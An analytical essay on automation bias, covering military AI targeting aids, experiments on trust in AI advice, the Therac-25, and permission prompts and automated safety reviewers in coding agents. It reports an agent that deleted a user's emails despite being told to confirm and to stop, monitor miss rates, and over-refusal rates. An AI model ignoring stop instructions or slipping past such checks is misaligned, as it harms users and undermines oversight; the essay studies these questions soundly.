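Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. According to press reports, Gospel recommends mainly buildings as targets, and Lavender scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Ben Daniel's sharply critical essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) notes that the Israeli military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

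Sources disagree about how long people spent reviewing Lavender's output. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog post about the Israeli experiments, *AI for Military Support* (2026), quotes the researchers' summary of the early reports. According to that summary, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets, and many operators approved its suggestions "in as little as 20 seconds". Ben Daniel also writes that targets were approved in seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The Israeli military's principle that only a commander can decide to use force does not set how long the commander must spend on the decision.

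Both accounts could be partly true. If senior commanders decide that their forces may attack anyone above a certain score, an officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm the score is following policy. The important judgement is then the commanders' choice of threshold, and how good that choice was depends on how well they knew the error rate at that score. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a biased operator.

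At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 recommendations in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, or a month of ten-hour days for 20 people. A large army could find 20 people, although it may have had few analysts with the right training. If reviews really took only 20 seconds, a staff shortage would only partly explain why they were so short.

### Friend or enemy?

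Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow an AI on a simple military task. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants compared an aircraft's features with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst after answering, and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

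People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough about a technology to trust it but too little to see its limits. People who had done well in practice also switched less. After AI advice, those with perfect practice scores switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

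These figures measure how much influence the AI had, but not whether people's trust was calibrated. Horowitz and Kahn describe the least knowledgeable group as somewhat averse to AI and the most knowledgeable as balanced, yet the balanced group switched less often than the averse one. Those labels depend on whether people switched at the right times, and the study offers some evidence on this. Among participants with the least confidence in their own ability, accuracy after advice to correct a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

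Many participants also had good reason to follow advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to an AI, and deferring is sensible if they believe the AI has been well tested.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

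| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The advice was wrong in about half of the trials, so the chance of following wrong advice when it was given was about twice as high. The last row gives the researchers' estimates from a statistical model. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

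The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues counted every failure to switch as a rejection. They describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest that they also included advice that agreed with it. Each cadet did five easier trials, and about 44% of all trials came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easier trials with advice, almost exactly the number in the table. Many of the supposed rejections were therefore probably cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer.

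If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, the cadets kept their first answer in 89% of those trials. They got 77% of practice rounds right, so they are unlikely to have been wrong at first in nearly all of them, and the figure probably includes trials in which their first answer was already right. The near-identical rates for cadets and the public are therefore poor evidence that both groups were equally averse to algorithms. Neither rate could have been much above 50% because the AI was right only about half the time.

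The evidence on wrong advice is better, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference between cadets and other students. Cadets were much better at the task, and they may differ from other students in ways that led them to West Point. The difference on wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. They did not adjust for country, although the comparison group came from nine countries.

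The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from tools that spread between the surveys. A public sample from 2025 might have trusted AI more because it had become useful, or less because people had seen it make things up. Without such a sample, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the difference in dates.

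Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in training, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The description did not predict accuracy in this experiment, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. Outside the experiment, paying attention to such a description is a good habit if somebody has tested the system honestly and in similar conditions.

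The cadets' attitudes were also mixed, which may help. They were more likely than the public to see many benefits in AI. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public sample leaned clearly towards agreement.

Neither survey tested errors of omission. In the rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI's silence made anyone less careful. In targeting, an omission could mean failing to notice a clinic next to a target because the software had not marked it. Laboratory research on alarms suggests that a system's silence and its alerts can affect people quite differently, so the cadets' resistance to wrong advice is weak evidence of how they would respond to silence.

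### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real system

For *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received intelligence from either the AI or human officers and decided whether to approve strikes.

Participants approved fewer strikes when the source was the AI, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. According to a comment on Schneier's post, this version showed three pieces of source data for each strike. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars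 have so often repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without being tested.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. But it can't show whether they trusted the machine the right amount, because the experiments measured approval without establishing whether each strike should have been approved. Suppose, for example, that officers consider 100 proposed strikes, of which 20 are mistakes. They approve 90, including 16 of the mistakes, when told that human analysts chose the targets, but only 80 when told that an AI chose them. Without knowing how many of those 80 are mistakes, we can't tell whether approving fewer strikes made their decisions better.

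If the ten extra strikes the officers refused were all mistakes, suspicion of the AI cut the number of mistaken strikes they approved from 16 to six. If those ten strikes were all sound, the officers lost all ten and still approved 16 mistaken ones. The approval rates are the same in both cases. In the second case, the officers approved 80% of the AI's mistaken strikes, which most people would call automation bias, even though they approved fewer strikes from the AI than from people.

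Calling this "aversion" raises a similar problem, because whether participants were too cautious depends on how accurate they should have expected the AI to be. If a real system makes more mistakes than human analysts do, greater caution is justified. Many strikes also have no agreed right answer, since people disagree about how much civilian harm a military gain can justify.

The effect of the added detail is hard to interpret for the same reason. Detail made the AI's recommendations as persuasive as a human officer's, but a plausible account of a wrong target could also be persuasive. To test whether detail improves judgement, researchers would need to include recommendations whose details reveal a mistake and see whether people refuse those more often.

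Participants may also have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching, as the reader who quoted the 20-second figure suggests. If they had heard the accusations about Lavender, they had another reason to show that they don't approve strikes without thinking.

### A gunner who can see the target

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in Australia on a task with right answers. In August and September 2024, each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a simulated remote gun with a mouse. In each clip, a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers, carrying a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

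Some clips had labels like those of an AI system that names the objects in a video. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly.

The trainees did need help. If the published estimates are read as an ordinary logit model, they imply that trainees with the sharper footage were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. They wrongly shot most of the people carrying cameras, and correct labels didn't noticeably reduce this error, though a sample of 81 could easily miss a moderate effect.

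Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. They also suggest that people trust what they see over what a device tells them. The drivers who ignored hazard warnings while watching the road behaved similarly. A gunner looking at a person can compare the label with what they see, but a commander who receives a name and a score from another building may have nothing to compare them with, and would be more likely to accept them or to reject the system altogether.

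### Hundreds of targets a day

At the rate Israel reported, its forces attacked about 430 targets a day. The cadets in the aircraft survey made only ten identifications, in a median of 12 minutes. A person who examines ten recommendations carefully may examine the four-hundredth much less carefully, as the New York clinicians did as reminders accumulated. Fatigue leads doctors to override warnings and would probably lead officers to approve strikes, because those choices keep work moving.

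The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, and an army would presumably not keep a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Each mistake a better targeting aid makes could therefore be harder to catch.

A system that makes 400 recommendations a day, 95% of them correct, would make 700 mistakes in 35 days. Reviewers who followed wrong advice as rarely as the West Point cadets would let through about 58 of them, while reviewers who approved everything would let through all 700. But the cadets had enough evidence to work out the right answer and had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may not be true of targeting staff.

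Giving an answer first matters because it leaves people with a view to defend, but targeting software often makes the first selection itself. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. A commander may reject half of the buildings on a list and still never consider the ones the software left out, or whether to strike at all. None of the four experiments tested the effect of this preselection.

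Pressure from superiors can also lead officers to approve a system's recommendations. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the Gaza war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets. If the account is accurate, lower-ranking officers had a strong reason to approve recommendations whatever they thought of the software. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues more generally that people deliberate less when commanders measure success by the speed and scale of targeting.

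Even perfect review of each strike would not limit the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky considers this lack of a limit a more serious risk than automation bias, though his argument is theoretical. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only so many. To illustrate, he contrasts a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Each strike might pass legal review while the overall destruction far exceeds what was previously possible.

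One remedy he discusses is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would work more like a hard veto than current law, which leaves commanders broad discretion. He acknowledges that it might also encourage the defending side to hide its forces among civilians.

Shereshevsky and Ben Daniel disagree about how much difference the software made. Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without it. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems. Israel's political leaders wanted more targets than the existing process could supply, which supports Ben Daniel's view that the shortage of targets was a real constraint. But if Netanyahu didn't care whether the buildings were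 approved targets, his government might have found another way around the shortage.

### What military rules ask for

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last substantially revised in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and for training in what a system can and can't do. These requirements should help reduce automation bias, but the word "appropriate" does not specify how long a person must spend on a decision or how many errors they must catch.

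The directive applies to weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to a person seems to fall largely outside it. In July 2026, Tan was still arguing that its definitions needed updating. That month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a move in Congress to legislate, though the panel's approval alone does not make the rules law.

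The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments from 2023, asks states to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI, so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This applies to both commanders and operators, and covers decision aids as well as weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

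At the United Nations, government experts have been discussing autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional arms. Kahn and colleagues quote a non-binding draft from May 2025 that would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at a review conference in November 2026. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes this outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

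Critics doubt that armies can meet such duties while using AI to speed up targeting. Legal scholars, including Dorsey and Bo (2025) in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, worry that officers will passively accept the software's output. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Hawley reached a similar conclusion about Patriot crews.

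The experiments give some reason for less pessimism, because they show that people with military training can resist a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues see training as a promising remedy, and the Political Declaration also relies on it. But their study can't separate the effects of training from those of selection and skill, and a trained officer with 20 seconds and no independent evidence still has little basis for judging a recommendation. An army could satisfy the declaration's wording by training officers well on automation bias, even if it then gave them 400 recommendations a day.

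Armies could test whether their reviewers catch mistakes by planting recommendations known to be wrong among the real ones, with a safeguard to block any planted strike that a reviewer approves. The share of planted mistakes that reviewers rejected would be much better evidence than a training certificate or an approval rate. It would probably still overstate how often they catch real ones, because an army can plant only the kinds of mistake it already knows how to recognise.

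## Permission prompts and refusals in AI agents

Like targeting staff, anyone who uses an AI agent to write code or operate a computer may have to review a machine's proposals hundreds of times a day. These users usually have no training for it. The case of a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s shows how people in that position can learn to continue despite warnings.

### The proceed key

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with electron beams or X-rays, and stopped when it detected a fault. The operator had to reset the machine after some faults, but could press P to proceed after others, up to five times. The message was often just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. According to *The Operator Interface*, a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified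 that most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a radiation overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and a reading that showed far too small a dose. The intercom was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator had only the machine's reading to judge by, and she pressed P to proceed. The reading was wrong, and the patient had already received a massive overdose. He felt a second shock as he tried to get up, and he died five months later.

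Three weeks later the same operator saw the same message with another patient. This time she ran to help him instead of pressing P, but he died too. The habit of proceeding can therefore explain only part of the harm. Leveson and Turner call the interface "really a side issue" compared with a design that relied on software for safety. Even so, the US regulator made the manufacturer write clearer messages and require a full reset after any dose malfunction.

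### Ordinary users as supervisors

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a default in which Claude Code can read files but has to ask before making changes or running most commands. The user can therefore veto any change and most commands.

The veto works only if the software enforces it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

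Many users say they don't read every permission request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

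Reading the prompt may not help much either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

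Some steps are harmful only because of what came before. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into the report. The request to send the report then looks normal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information the prompt showed.

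| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People with more information got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than just refusing more of everything. Their sensitivity, *d′*, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last version, though the difference between the last two versions could be chance. But the better decisions took twice as long. Someone with 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and might not keep that up.

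### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's first account of its automatic check, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

These approval rates could reflect inattention, or they could mean that nearly all the requests were safe. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, only one percentage point less than a person who approves everything without reading it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved.

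Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans are easier to understand than commands and come up less often, though users may reject many of them for being poor rather than dangerous.

Planting a known danger among real requests gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

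The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the study may understate how careful people are. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. But the fall during the session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes didn't change. It looks like the alert fatigue seen in clinicians.

People did much better in the other two experiments. They refused 45% of unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues, even with the short description, and about 60% of unrequested actions in one group of Yan's study. Unsafe requests were far more common in these experiments, making up half of the requests in Hossain's and 7 of 18 in Yan's. People may look less carefully for dangers that are rare, though the tasks and participants also differed.

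### Fewer prompts, but no more care

Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of travel and email. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action, and approved these seven 40% of the time.

In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, so 70% of the prompts concerned an unrequested action, compared with 39% in the first group. If unreliable alarms were the main problem, these people should have been more careful, but they approved 46%.

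A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their rules and decisions blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the first group, yet they felt no less in control. Perhaps setting rules had already made them feel protected.

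Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many users would welcome that. The experiment measured whether people kept the agent to its task, which is not quite the same as preventing harm.

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

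That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or because the agent was slow or doing too much. An interruption can also come too late. Only about 0.8% of agent actions in a separate Anthropic sample appeared to be irreversible, but approval beforehand matters most for those actions.

### An automatic check in place of the prompt

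In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automatic check the default for many Claude Code users. Routine actions proceed without review, and a language model reviews the rest. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them.

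On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of safe actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate.

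Still, the check caught far more of the planted commands than the paid testers did, blocking 937 of 1,053. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful engineer working on an important database might add much more. Anthropic's first account says the check is arguably a step backwards for people who actually review every action, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

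The check also seems to work better than manual approval in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### A thousand actions a day

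If a user's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the published rates apply to all of them, the check will wrongly block about four safe actions a day. The number of dangerous actions it misses depends on what share of all actions are dangerous. Nobody has published that figure, so the table uses three assumed values. The last column assumes that a person catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did.

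| Dangerous actions per 1,000 | Share of blocks that are correct | Missed by the check | Missed by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | One every two months | One every 12 days |
| 1 | 17% | One every six days | Six a week |
| 10 | 68% | 1.7 a day | 8.6 a day |

In the first two rows, most blocks are false alarms, and a person who received them would probably start to ignore them. The check mostly avoids this by reporting the block to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. The user hears about a block only if the agent asks for help or can't make progress, for example after three blocks in a row.

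OpenAI's system works in a similar way. It keeps most actions inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can do little damage. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Trębacz and colleagues report that 720 needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer denied seven of these. The agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in the other three. At that rate, a user with 1,000 actions a day would face one question about every three days instead of 72 prompts daily.

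The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Both companies say their checks can't guarantee safety. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, whether or not anyone spots the danger. Adding one to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, according to InfoQ (2026).

### When the model says no

A language model can also refuse a request without offering the user a button to override the refusal. This is a hard veto for that model, but the user can still do the job by hand or try another model. Refusing a legitimate request, called over-refusal, is equivalent to a false alarm.

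The automatic checks give some idea of how common over-refusal can be, since they too are language models deciding whether to let something through. Anthropic reported that the same model, checking the same actions, had an over-refusal rate of 8.5% when told to err towards blocking and 0.4% when asked to reason carefully. A version that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages missed the fewest dangers, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

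OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals were probably right, because users sometimes approve dangerous requests. People in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues also refused 8% to 14% of safe requests, though they had more reason to be suspicious because half of all the requests were unsafe.

These figures may not apply well to chatbots that answer questions on medicine or computer security. A coding agent's check can compare an action with what the user asked for, whereas a chatbot often has to infer why the user is asking.

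Users also find it harder to judge whether such a refusal was justified. A terrain warning protects the pilot who hears it, but a refusal often protects other people from the user. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question and one of them means harm. Refusing them all may be worthwhile if the harm would be severe enough. But the other 999 will still think, correctly, that the refusal was a mistake in their case, and nothing that happens afterwards will give them a reason to trust the model's refusals more.

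Some users may respond to refusals by switching to a more permissive model. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with approvals leads Codex users to switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Changing models can be almost as easy. However, neither account measures how refusals affect the choice of model, so the link between refusals and switching is an inference from how people treat permission prompts.

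Explaining a refusal may help, since unexplained refusals frustrated people in the AI-pilot experiment. OpenAI's reviewer explains its denials to the agent, which then finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. A person who knows the objection can likewise rephrase an innocent request or supply missing context, though a model can't always verify what the person says.

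## Displays that show confidence and limits

The message "Malfunction 54" did not show the Therac-25 operator how serious the fault was or how far to trust the dose reading beside it. A better display could have shown how strong the evidence of danger was, how confident the machine was, why it had paused, or where the limit lay. Researchers have tested all these kinds of display. Some help people tell right vetoes from wrong ones, while others mainly make people agree with the machine more often.

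### Amber and red

An ordinary alarm looks the same whether the evidence of danger is just above the threshold or far above it. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin and two colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which have more than one threshold. In the usual version, evidence between two thresholds produces a warning, and stronger evidence produces an alarm. The detector's sensitivity stays the same, but the display also shows roughly how strong the evidence is.

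In 2014 Manzey's laboratory compared one-color and two-color alerts in a study of 60 people using its simulated chemical plant. Every system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. Half the participants saw all 68 in red. The other half saw 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings that the product was "possibly" faulty.

| | All alerts red | Amber warnings | Red alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
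| Repaired, when nobody could check | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked first, when people could | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without checking, when people could check | 1% | 1% | 63% |

People who couldn't check made fewer wrong decisions with two colours than with one, while those who could check made few mistakes either way. The two-colour group also filled more orders in both conditions, probably because it spent less time on alerts. But the cry-wolf effect had only shifted to the amber warnings, and people who couldn't check ignored 69% of them.

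A later experiment in the same laboratory suggests that an alarm that sounds less often can do better still. It compared four systems with equally sensitive detectors, and none of the 59 participants could check the alerts. Two systems were ordinary alarms. The one with a low threshold was right 43% of the time, while the one with a higher threshold was right 69% of the time but stayed silent on more faults. The other two systems used the low threshold but graded their alerts into two or three levels. People missed the fewest faults with the higher-threshold alarm because they obeyed it so consistently. Most people with three levels of alert ignored the lowest, and half treated the top two alike, so in effect they were using an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold.

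About 30% of the containers were faulty, and missing a fault was no worse than making a needless repair. The hypothetical gate A shows what grading alerts might do when danger is rare. A second threshold could turn 18 of its 509 alerts red, and about eight of those would be correct. The other 491 would be amber, with about one in 270 correct. If operators overrode 10% of the correct red alerts and 90% of the correct amber ones, about 2.5 dangerous actions would get through, compared with nine when all the alerts looked alike.

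If the gate showed only red alerts, 2.7 dangerous actions would get through. Reviewing the amber warnings would take about four hours and stop about one more dangerous action in every 55,000 actions. An automatic second check, like the one in Claude Code, would probably handle these warnings better than a person.

### Confidence that changes with the situation

A system can also show how likely it is to be right at a given moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Bad advice can be dangerous because ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for largely opposite responses. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated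 reading of its confidence.

The pilots with the updated reading had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

In another icing study, Sarter and others compared displays that told pilots what to do with displays that described the aircraft's condition. Both kinds helped when they were right, but when the display was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, particularly if it gave commands or the icing was unfamiliar.

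A confidence reading helps only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the cases a system marks 80% prove correct. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had to correct the scores of their text classifiers before showing them to anyone. Roughly, such a correction replaces each score with the share of past cases with that score that proved correct.

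The correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose engineers calibrate an aircraft identifier on test data in which half the contacts are hostile, and it marks a new contact as 80% likely to be hostile. The evidence is then four times as common among hostile contacts as among friendly ones. The odds that the contact is hostile are

odds after the evidence = 4 × odds before the evidence

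In the test data, the odds that a contact was hostile started at 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 1, or 80%. If only one contact in 100 is hostile, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 4 to 99, or about 4%. The display will still show 80% unless someone adjusts the system. For Patriot crews in 2003, fewer than one contact in 100 was a real missile.

Engineers can adjust for a new base rate if they know it, but unfamiliar inputs are harder to correct for. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, a paper on a safety gate for robots, acknowledges that uncertainty estimates may be less reliable in scenarios missing from the calibration data. The displayed estimate may therefore be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where an operator most needs it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated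 Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people have to keep adjusting their reliance on a system as its performance changes. That is hard to do if the display keeps showing the same number.

Showing a probability of success may also lead people to check the underlying data less. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators and find alternative airports for six aircraft at a time. When the software only recommended a runway, the pilots looked at the underlying weather reports or charts 62% to 65% of the time. When it also gave the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, they did so 28% to 44% of the time.

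When the software rated its own recommendation as risky, the pilots looked at other options more than three quarters of the time. They did so half as often when it rated the risk as low, which is sensible if the ratings are accurate. The experiment didn't test misleading probabilities, so it can't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed one.

### Do explanations expose mistakes?

In the experiment by Sadler and colleagues, adding the reasons behind the probability had almost no further effect on checking, although an explanation could in principle help more than a number by letting a person see where the machine's reasoning goes wrong.

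Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations on 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. In many earlier studies, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people defer to it would improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

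On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that led the AI to its answer made no significant difference (88%). In the other tasks, too, explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone, even when a person wrote them. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The added detail in the Israeli targeting experiments may have had the same effect.

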